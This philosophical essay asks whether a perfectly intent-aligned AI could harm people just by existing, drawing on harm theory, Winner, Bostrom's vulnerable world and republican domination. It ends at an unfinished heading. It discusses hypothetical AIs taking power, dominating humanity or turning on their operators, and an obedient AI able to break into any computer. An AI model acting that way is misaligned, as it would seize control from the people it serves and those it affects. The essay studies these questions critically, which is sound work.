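# Can a Perfectly Intent-Aligned AI Still Be Harmful Simply by Existing?

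## What perfect intent alignment rules out, and what "harmful by existing" means

AI alignment is the effort to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that this effort will fail and a highly capable system will work against the people who built it. Suppose instead that the effort succeeds, and a very powerful AI always tries to do what the person or organisation in charge of it wants. Could it still harm people without anyone ordering it to, merely because something with its abilities exists? People have long argued about what railways and nuclear reactors do to the societies that build them, though neither has aims of its own. Much of the disagreement about AI is over what "aligned", "existing" and "harm" mean.

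### Trying to do what the operator wants

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the narrow sense of "aligned", which he also calls intent alignment. An AI is aligned with an operator, the person or organisation whose intentions it serves, if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano gave an example of the opposite, a system that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

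According to CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, intent alignment is what researchers most often mean by "alignment". The chapter illustrates the alternatives with an assistant sent to fetch coffee. The assistant might follow the literal words, make the coffee the way the person likes it, suggest tea because coffee would be unhealthy, or act in the person's best interests whatever the instruction was. Intent alignment is closest to making the coffee the way the person likes it.

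The definition concerns motive, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes. An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is still aligned if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. Christiano even allows that it might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The definition doesn't restrict the operator's goals either, so a poisoner's aligned assistant tries to help with the poisoning. Because the definition describes a relation between the AI and its operator, other people, such as a neighbour or a business rival, matter only as far as the operator cares about them. CeSIA treats the case of many people with many AIs as a separate problem, in which it becomes harder to distinguish AIs taking power from people using AIs to take power.

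"Perfectly" therefore has to carry some weight. Take it to mean that the AI tries to do what its operator wants at all times, including in situations unlike any it met in training, and that it has no hidden aims waiting for a better moment. It is sensible to grant it competence as well, although Christiano's definition does not require this, because a machine that wrecks things through clumsiness would tell us nothing about whether obedience is enough. The character of the operator stays open, as does the matter of who the operator will be in ten years' time. (On some broader definitions, an AI that helped its operator to hurt others would not count as aligned in the first place, and part of the question would disappear by definition.)

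One case that meets the conditions is an assistant that can enter any computer system in the world, including hospital records, bank ledgers, power station controls and anybody's phone. It perfectly obeys its single owner, who uses it to answer letters and keep a calendar and never tells it to break into anything. Its capability, meaning what it could do if directed, is enormous, but its conduct and its owner's are blameless. Does the assistant harm anyone?

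### Accident, misuse and structure

People who write about AI risk have often divided it into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is harm that an operator intends and the AI helps to carry out. Perfect alignment and competence together prevent accidents but not misuse, which they may make easier because a perfectly obedient system does not refuse.

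Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this pair of categories leaves out a great deal, because both cover only the last step before the harm. The categories miss structural harm, which no person or AI intends and which comes from incentives and institutions. Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as their designers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case shows that structural harm is possible, not how common it is. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event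 set it off.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a more exact test. It divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural harms as those that come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to a single person's conduct, or to a single system's alignment or safeguards, would have averted. Perfectly aligning one system therefore will not prevent a structural harm, but the definition does not settle whether aligning all of them would. Later, the paper describes structural risks a little differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes stretch over enough time that people could in principle counteract them. A panic that breaks out in one afternoon, after news of the all-entering assistant leaks,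 could meet the earlier definition but would be too quick to meet the later one.

The assistant is hard to place in the scheme for another reason. Its owner could delete it at any time, so if its bare existence harms people, a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented the harm. The harm is therefore not structural on the earlier wording, and it is not an accident or a case of misuse either. Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything, and "harmful by existing" seems to fall outside them.

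There is also some disagreement about what the label "structural" implies for blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, took it to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. But a single case could accurately be called an accident, negligence, or the product of a market. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

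### What it takes for a capability to "exist"

The word "existing" is at least as ambiguous as "aligned". The assistant might sit on its owner's computer, never used for a break-in, with nobody else aware of what it can do. Other people might know about it, or might be able to buy, copy or steal one themselves. Or such assistants might already be so widely adopted that firms and governments have rearranged their work around them. People casually call all four situations "a world where the technology exists", but an argument that succeeds for one can fail for another.

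The railway case is an argument about adoption. Generals were under pressure because whole armies had built their plans on railway timetables; the existence of locomotives alone would not have constrained them. The same goes for several other harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe list, such as monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. In those cases people use the capability constantly, and that use causes the harm, although none of them intends it. It is therefore a stretch to say that the capability does harm by existing.

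In their nuclear example, by contrast, the harm comes from what governments believe AI can do. Some analysts fear that AI could let a state track and destroy the hidden missiles and submarines that another state relies on to strike back. A government that believed its deterrent had become insecure would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI systems at all. A false rumour of the capability could do as much damage as the real thing, whereas a completely secret capability would create no such pressure. Dismantling the system would not help much unless the other side could be sure it was gone.

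If others can obtain the assistant, its first owner's restraint matters much less, and misuse is again the obvious worry. A secret, unused assistant is the purest case of harm by existing, and the hardest to argue for. Some philosophers think that unchecked power over other people is bad for them even when it isn't used, and their argument applies directly to this case. It may not apply to the other cases, since the power is less one-sided once everybody owns such an assistant.

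### Worse off than what?

The most widely held theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, defines harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Hanna (2015) states it formally in *Harm*: an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of the event. This account does not require anyone to act, since a tree blown down by the wind can harm a person as much as a tree that somebody fells. It therefore allows, at least in principle, that a thing could harm people by existing.

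On this account, whether the assistant harms anyone depends on whether its ability to break in makes someone's life go worse. If nobody knows about that ability and the owner never uses it, other people's lives presumably go as they would have without it, so nobody is harmed. But if the news gets out, a hospital might take its records offline as a precaution. A patient whose operation is delayed as a result is worse off than they would have been, although neither the owner nor the assistant has done anything to them.

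Pre-emption is one of several difficulties with the account that matter for AI. If you punch someone and break their nose, but another person would otherwise have done the same a moment later, the victim is no worse off than they would have been, so it seems you have not harmed them. Likewise, if a rival firm would have built the same AI assistant within weeks, the existence of this particular one makes hardly any difference to anybody. The philosopher Neil Feit proposed a repair that attributes the harm to the smallest group of events such that the victim would have been better off had none of them occurred. On this view, the firms' projects can harm people jointly even if no single project does, which seems the more natural verdict.

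The comparison may also have no definite answer. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true nor untrue that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event. If he is right about these cases, the problem must be far worse for a technology that spreads through a whole society. There is probably no fact about how the following thirty years would have gone without it.

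Whether AI has harmed someone can also depend on the baseline. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) distinguishes accounts that define harm as being worse off from those that define it as being badly off. It defends a version that compares a person's situation with an earlier time rather than with what would otherwise have happened. Someone might earn less than before AI arrived, but more than they would have earned without it. They have been harmed if the baseline is the past, but not if it is a world without AI.

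Showing that a perfectly aligned AI would do some harm by existing does not show that it would be better not to build it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) discusses the objection that, if harm means ending up worse off, nobody can be harmed by an act that also benefits them. The usual reply distinguishes being worse off in some respect from being worse off overall. If hospitals improve their defences because they fear the assistant, a patient whose operation was delayed might still benefit in the end from the better security, but the delay harmed that patient in one respect. If the gains go to other people, the patient is worse off overall, however large those gains are.

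### Is a risk already a harm?

In the secret case, the assistant still puts people at risk, because its owner's intentions might change, or the owner might die and leave it to a crueller heir. If neither happens, and the people in danger never learn of it, they have faced what philosophers call a pure risk. Does that risk itself harm them?

The dominant view is that a risk of harm is not itself a harm, as Zhou's *Undesirably risky affairs* acknowledges, though it argues the opposite. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that a risk by itself cannot interfere with anyone's interests. Imagine that Adam is sitting on a park bench while Beth, unseen, aims a revolver at him. She reasonably believes that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, but the round is a blank. Rowe holds that the risk exists only in Beth's mind, and that her belief does not set Adam back. In a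 second case, a gun will fire at Adam if a machine draws ball 13 out of twenty. Suppose a perfect predictor foresees that ball 13 will not come up. Someone who looked after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that these cases depend on the wrong idea of risk. On this account, risk is the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have given all the relevant knowable facts. Such a risk does not depend on what anyone actually believes, and it can set back a person's interest in safety, just as the temperature can make it unsafe to go for a run whether or not the runner has checked it. In the predictor case, if anyone could foresee with certainty that ball 13 would stay in the machine, then the risk to Adam was zero, and the example proves nothing about real risks.

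On this reply, if the owner's character is so settled that an ideal reasoner could be certain there would never be a break-in, the assistant poses no risk and so causes no harm through risk, even on the theory most favourable to finding such harm. For there to be a risk, "the owner never uses it that way" has to mean that the owner merely happens not to. Stefánsson also assumes that harm is a setback to a legitimate interest, which is easier to show than that someone's life goes worse.

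Zhou argues that facing such risks is bad for people because they do not want to face them. But most of us want to avoid the risk of injury because we want to avoid injury, and if the injury never comes, it is hard to say what we have lost. A theory on which risk is itself harmful also seems to get the amount of harm wrong. If two people suffer the same electric shock, but one had faced twice the risk of it, the theory implies that this person suffered more harm overall.

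Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, separates the claim that a risk is itself a loss of well-being from the claim that it has harmful consequences for the people who bear it. The second claim is much easier to accept, but those consequences mostly arise when people know or at least suspect that they are in danger, so a secret assistant would mostly not cause them. The case that a secret assistant is harmful therefore looks weak, at least if harm means that somebody's life goes worse. Rowe allows that imposing a risk can be wrong even when it harms nobody, so the owner may still be doing wrong by keeping the assistant.

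## The view that some technologies force a particular kind of society

Even if a risk by itself harms nobody, people seldom ignore a serious one. They lock up the dangerous thing, watch those who work near it and put somebody in charge of access. On one view, certain technologies require arrangements like these, whoever owns them and however well they work. The classic statement of this view is the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980).

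Winner was answering social scientists who held that technology itself doesn't matter, only the social or economic system around it. He thought their view usefully corrected the idea that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society to fit. But taken literally, it implies that we can learn nothing from looking at the machines. He uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He thinks artifacts can have politics in two quite different ways, and only one of them supports the idea that a technology could harm people by existing.

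### Politics that people design in

How somebody designs or places a machine sometimes settles a dispute. Historians now contest Winner's most famous example, the low bridges that Robert Moses built on Long Island, but he gives others. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines at his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the old process at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then, McCormick had used them to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised the union.

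The tomato harvester is a more interesting case because nobody meant harm by it. Researchers at the University of California worked on the machine from the late 1940s. It cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and collects it in a single pass. Breeders developed tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive the handling. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton over picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. California had roughly 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the harvest had grown substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a long-standing pattern in which publicly funded agricultural research favoured big agribusiness.

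The harvester shows that a machine can do exactly what its owners want and still leave thousands of people worse off, but not that it can do so just by existing. Farmers had to buy it and drive it through the fields, and a smaller or cheaper machine might have kept more of them in business. Winner himself says that for all his examples of this kind, one can easily imagine a similar device with very different political results. People have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and they lose most of it once they have invested money and formed habits around a particular design.

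### Technologies that need a certain kind of authority

Winner makes the more troubling claim that some technologies don't allow this flexibility. He calls a technology inherently political if it requires, or is strongly compatible with, a particular arrangement of power.

He takes an early version of the claim from Friedrich Engels's short 1872 essay "On Authority", written against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. Engels asks them to imagine that the revolution has already happened and the workers own the factories. In a cotton mill, the thread still has to pass through several operations in different rooms, and the steam engine sets the timing. The workers therefore have to keep fixed hours and obey whoever coordinates the work, or production stops. Engels thought the same was true of railways and of ships at sea. He called a big factory's machinery "much more despotic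 than the small capitalists who employ workers". His close collaborator Marx apparently disagreed. In *Capital*, Marx expected mechanisation to make the factory hierarchy obsolete.

In the strong version of this view, a system can't operate unless certain social conditions hold, much as a car can't run without wheels. In the weak version, a technology only suits certain social relationships. Advocates of solar power in the 1970s made a weak claim when they said that small, scattered installations suit local self-government, though nothing about solar power requires democracy.

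Winner also distinguishes conditions internal to the system, like the discipline in Engels's mill, from conditions external to it, like democracy in the town that buys the solar panels. Engels's claim is strong but internal, and he treated its consequences for the rest of society as a separate question. Showing that a technology forces a particular kind of society on everyone would require a claim that is both strong and external, which is much harder to defend.

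The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example. He writes that "as long as it exists at all", it needs a centralised and rigidly hierarchical chain of command, whatever the character of the government that owns it. (Nuclear command is more complicated in practice.) His claim is about the bomb's existence rather than its use, since even a bomb that nobody ever drops needs guarding. The bomb is also an obedient device, and soldiers guard it because somebody else might set it off, not because it might defy its owners. Making an AI perfectly obedient would not remove that reason for strict control, and may strengthen it, because a great deal then depends on who operates the AI.

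If a technology does force a particular kind of society, the important decision is whether to adopt it. A society can adopt a flexible technology and argue about the details afterwards. But if the technology is inherently political, Winner thinks that neither a different design nor a change from capitalism to socialism would make a significant difference. He considered supporters of nuclear power "dead wrong" to believe that better reactors and waste disposal could fix its social effects.

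### Plutonium, and how far the guarding spreads

The bomb's chain of command might stay inside the military base, and Winner says democracies must try to keep it there. His best evidence that they can fail comes from a 1975 law review article by Russell Ayres on a proposal to recycle plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Plutonium is toxic, and terrorists or criminals might steal it. Ayres predicted that as the amount of plutonium grew, so would the pressure to remove judicial and legislative checks on the executive. Winner writes that nuclear workers and even ordinary citizens might face background checks, covert surveillance, wiretaps, informers and possibly emergency measures under martial law. Ayres thought that if somebody did steal plutonium, hardly any objection could prevent "turning the country upside down" to recover it.

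This comes close to harm by mere existence, because the pressure for surveillance builds even if nobody misuses or steals the plutonium. But Ayres was making a forecast, and a government under that pressure may not give in to it. France has recycled plutonium as reactor fuel for decades, and its courts and parliament still function. The prediction looks too strong as a general rule, though Ayres may be right that a growing stockpile pushes a government toward surveillance.

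Winner uses "requires" to mean practical rather than logical necessity. He grants that nothing is absolutely required where people make and maintain the systems. But he argues that reasons of practical necessity tend to crowd out all others. Somebody who suggests that workers should help run the factory, for example, is told that this is no way to run a railroad. His claim is therefore partly about machines and partly about which arguments people will listen to.

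Winner is also less certain about most large systems than he is about the atom bomb. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued that nineteenth-century railways needed a hierarchy of salaried managers because traditional family firms couldn't run them. Defenders of self-management replied by pointing to car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. Winner concludes that many large systems are highly compatible with central control, but that whether they require it remains open. He calls his position "both/and" because some technologies are flexible, some are not, and a single system can have parts of each kind. Context also matters, since a ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but at the dock it needs only a caretaker.

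### The vulnerable world

Nearly forty years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an argument of the same form about civilisation as a whole in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

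Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his scenario, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Governments might have closed physics departments or, after a few cities were destroyed, confiscated all glass. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed anyway, because among millions of people there are always some who would use such a weapon for revenge, extortion or ideology, or out of curiosity.

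Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every small group from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

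Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups will bring it about. The more damage a single attack does, the less easy it has to be.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, for example, each superpower might have felt safe only if it attacked first.
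- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each have an ordinary reason to do something slightly damaging, and the total is ruinous. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the same emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden danger, so that even well-coordinated people would go ahead and be wrong. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter.

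Types 1, 2a and 2b do not depend on any machine disobeying anyone.

Bostrom dismisses a general halt to technological development as unrealistic and ruinous. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, though this would only buy time against a lasting vulnerability. Changing people's motives would do little about easy nukes. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent, because in many scenarios a handful of people would be enough to cause the catastrophe. The remaining options are extremely effective preventive policing, mainly for Type 1 vulnerabilities, and strong global governance, mainly for Type 2a. Some vulnerabilities would need both. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI screens the footage, and officers intervene when something looks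 suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

In Winner's terms, Bostrom's claim is strong and external, because the whole of society must take a certain form or face devastation. Winner described the political sacrifices nuclear power requires so that a society could choose not to adopt it, but in Bostrom's scenarios one country's refusal achieves little, because somebody elsewhere will make the same discovery.

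The argument also gives a fairly clear case of a capability that harms people without anyone using it. Suppose the easy weapon exists and the policing works perfectly, so that no bomb ever goes off but everyone has lost their privacy. People may be better off than they would be with the weapon and no policing, but they are worse off, at least in privacy, than if nobody had found the recipe. On the comparative account of harm, the second comparison determines whether the recipe harmed them.

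### Is the world vulnerable?

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make ruin near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He takes both hypotheses seriously. He argues that whether a "recipe for ruin" exists depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a new pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets. He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere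 of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium. Fire would be almost unknown there until somebody learned enough chemistry to start one, and then it would sweep across the surface. The same knowledge would be harmless on a planet with different sand.

If danger depends on the surroundings, people can sometimes remove it by changing the surroundings instead of watching each other. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, but he suspects that protection against nuclear weapons may never become affordable. Nielsen wants a solution that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions, science and technology, though he has come to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should go on forever.

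In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look random. He would rather map the space of possible technologies in advance, like the technology tree in a strategy game, and steer research away from the dangerous branches. Bostrom concedes part of this, since his proposal to slow some technologies makes sense only if there is some clue to which ones are dangerous before anyone invents them. It is unclear whether anyone could draw such a map. Ćirković mostly replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, but that gives little reason to expect the mapping to succeed.

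His other objection seems stronger. The apocalyptic residual has no fixed size, and he argues that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy everything. A worldwide surveillance state might then enlarge the group it exists to catch. His main example is fictional. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the scientist Ye Wenjie invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. Bostrom could answer that police able to stop anybody would stop these people too. But that reply works only if policing is near-perfect, and the extra enemies might make things worse while a state is still building the system.

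Bostrom admits that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. The surveillance system would also have to exist before it was needed, because the warning before a Type 1 disaster could be as short as hours or days. He suggests that a state might build it and leave it mostly unused, but accepts that even on standby it could make oppression more likely. The system would then be an enormous capability held in reserve, so anyone who worries about what the all-entering assistant does to people while idle has the same reason to worry about this system.

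### Which features of AI are fixed?

Some recent work applies Winner's categories directly to AI. In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) argue that the need for data, expertise and infrastructure when governments use AI requires a new, more horizontal structure of governance and attracts partnerships with private companies. A ministry that can't supply these things itself ends up sharing some of its authority with firms that can, even if the software does exactly what the ministry asks. The paper's use of "requires" for the governance structure and "attracts" for the partnerships roughly matches Winner's strong and weak versions. The weak claim about partnerships is easier to accept, because a rich and determined enough state could hire the experts and build the infrastructure itself.

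The sociologist Gina Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, goes further and argues that AI tends inherently towards centralisation and control. She reports that two American companies control 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity. But that figure describes the market at one moment, and different investment or competition law could change it. Neff concludes that democracy's survival depends on rebuilding digital technologies around accountability, which makes sense only if people can rebuild them. In that respect, the AI she describes is more like the tomato harvester than the bomb. Winner also makes a weaker claim about computing than about nuclear weapons. According to Loeb's review *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, the 2020 edition of Winner's book *The Whale and the Reactor* says only that the internet "could become a seedbed for concentrated, ultimately authoritarian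 power".

Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, doubt that Winner's approach applies unchanged to algorithms. A bridge can sort people in the same way for decades because its design stays the same. A social media feed keeps adjusting to what its users do, so nobody can infer its politics from a fixed design. Their case is social media, not AI assistants, and they grant that platforms have some lasting features, such as moderation policies. AI also depends on buildings, chips and power lines that are about as durable as a bridge. The argument is a reason not to treat an algorithm's behaviour as permanently fixed, but it doesn't show that everything around the algorithm is flexible.

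The need for huge computing centres seems to come from current engineering, since nothing in the idea of a capable AI requires them. This need encourages concentration now because few organisations can pay for such centres, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

The ease of copying is harder to engineer away. A thief who takes plutonium leaves a gap in the store, and the authorities can at least hope to get it back. Copying an AI system's files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice, and the police could never be sure they had found every copy. Ayres worried that a search for stolen plutonium would turn the country upside down, but a search for copied software might never be finished. The system's obedience is also fixed if we assume perfect intent alignment, and it benefits whoever becomes the operator.

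As long as powerful AI needs scarce hardware in computing centres, a few companies or states hold it, which is Neff's worry. If it becomes cheap to run, many people can have their own copies, and Bostrom's argument for watching all of them begins to apply. Neither outcome follows from AI itself. In between, there could be a long period in which many people own capable systems and none is devastating enough to warrant a Panopticon.

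### The assistant that can enter any computer

On this view, there is little to object to in the assistant, as with the ship at the dock, while it stays secret and its owner uses it only for letters. Somebody has to control the password, which requires a small amount of Winner's internal authority, but that authority extends only to one household.

Once a government knew about the assistant, it would want to know who visits the owner, whom the owner employs and whether a copy has left the house. It might vet the staff, tap their phones or take the machine into custody, where officials would also need vetting. All these people would lose some privacy even though the assistant has never broken into anything. The harm depends on what others know and how they react, but it doesn't require misuse, and the reactions might be sensible.

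The surveillance might not be necessary. The assistant can enter hospital and power station computers because those computers have flaws. If the flaws can be repaired, a government could pay for repairs and watch fewer people. The weak version of Winner's claim would then fit better than the strong one, because the assistant would suit a society of close surveillance without requiring it. But if the assistant could get into any system, however well defended, repairs would be useless and the case would look more like the bomb.

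If anybody could obtain a copy, the world might be close to a Type 1 vulnerability, depending on how much damage one break-in could do. Perfect alignment would not protect against this, because each copy would serve its own operator, even one who wanted to shut down every hospital. Deleting the original might not help much either, since other people would know that such an assistant can be built. Nielsen observes that early warnings about the dangers of AI seem to have inspired several founders of today's leading AI companies, and news of the assistant could easily have the same effect.

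## The view that power over others is harmful even in obedient hands

A long tradition in political philosophy objects to one person being able to do as they like with another, even if they never do it. This objection applies to the mere power to order background checks and wiretaps, although these harm people only once somebody orders them. People who worry about powerful, obedient AI often fail to separate this objection from the prediction that whoever controls the AI will sooner or later abuse it. A guarantee that nobody will ever use the power would refute the prediction but would not answer the objection.

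### The kindly master

This view belongs to republicanism, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living defender, the philosopher Philip Pettit, gave three conditions for domination in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. One person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, they can do so arbitrarily, and the interference would affect choices the other person could otherwise make.

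According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), a person interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Interference is arbitrary if it is unchecked, even if it is not capricious or cruel. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes interference that is not arbitrary because the person subject to it sets the terms. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to wait 24 hours before returning it.

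The standard case of domination is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. Republicans think this slave is unfree, because the slave does everything by the master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time. The slave would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody stops you. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say the same of nineteenth-century wives whose husbands had wide legal powers over them but were decent men. Pettit's rough test for this kind of freedom is whether people can look others in the eye without having reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

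The assistant described earlier can enter any computer system, though its owner uses it only for letters and a calendar. The owner could use it to freeze a neighbour's bank account, delete a rival's files, or read anybody's messages and threaten to publish them, and nobody could stop it. On the republican view, the neighbour has already lost something, because they can live as they choose only with the owner's permission. This is so even if an ideal reasoner could be certain that the owner will never misuse the assistant. Since the loss doesn't depend on the chance of a break-in, the argument avoids the main difficulty with treating a risk as a harm.

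Republicans disagree about whether to call this loss a harm. According to Lovett and Pettit, the usual view is that freedom from domination is good for a person's well-being. If that is right, the comparative account of harm can count its loss as a harm. Others follow Kant and treat this freedom as something people owe one another. On their view, the neighbour has a complaint even if the loss doesn't make the neighbour's life worse.

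The neighbour doesn't need to know about any of this. Pettit thinks that someone who learns only later that they were in another's power will recognise that they weren't fully free at the time. But the person with the power does have to know. An owner who has never found out what the assistant can do has the material means to interfere but, in Pettit's view, not yet the power to do so. So the machine's existence is not enough for domination, because somebody also has to be aware that they could use it.

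### From a friendly master to an obedient one

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied the republican argument to superintelligent AI. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, the computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not solve the problem, because people would still be under the superintelligence's power, as pets are under the power of even a kind owner.

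Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI might ask people what they want and then carry out their decisions, much as a civil service does. On the republican view, people must also be able to check the power they live under, and the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one. People would then have good reason to flatter the machine, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect has a strong reason to stop the research.

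Sparrow's friendly AI has its own will and happens to be fond of people, whereas a perfectly intent-aligned AI uses all its abilities for its operator. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers need some way to challenge the decisions, or the algorithm may simply pass on the will of the people who made it. A perfectly intent-aligned AI passes on its operator's will in full.

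The operator, then, is probably not dominated. Sparrow would object that the AI could still turn on its operator if it wanted to, but he accepts that an AI designed so that it could never want to would preserve human freedom. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI or that it would count as a real agent. Pettit also allows that a purely internal restraint can be enough to prevent domination if it disables the will as a phobia does. An AI that cannot form the wish to defy its operator seems to fit that description, and the relationship begins to resemble the one between the drinker and the friend with the key.

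Everyone except the operator has exchanged one master for another, possibly a worse one, since a friendly AI would at least care about them and the operator may not. But people have more experience of restraining human rulers. Republicans think a state can have great power over its citizens without dominating them, provided that they share equal control over how it interferes. The same AI could therefore dominate millions of people if a private owner controlled it, and far fewer if it were controlled by a government that voters can really dismiss. The republican objection depends on who is in charge and who can remove them, whereas Winner's atom bomb needs a strict chain of command whoever owns it.

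### Might it be a price worth paying?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, grants Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and asks whether we should mind. He runs the same argument with God in place of the AI. A perfectly good God could interfere in anybody's choices, no human could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, then we should hope that there is no God, however good. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe it. (Not everyone will be troubled. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God.)

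Luck responds by denying that people should want as much freedom as possible. He describes two futures in which humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as is compatible with a dominator who intervenes only when it is right to.

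This shows at most that domination can be worth some loss of freedom, which Luck accepts would occur. He is also not confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. His reply helps very little when the AI is obedient. If humanity as a whole is the operator in his two futures, the intent-aligned AI is the one that goes along with the slaughter. If the operator is one person, the dominator is a flawed human being with extraordinary power, and the comparison with God is no longer reassuring.

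### If power is enough, does everybody dominate everybody?

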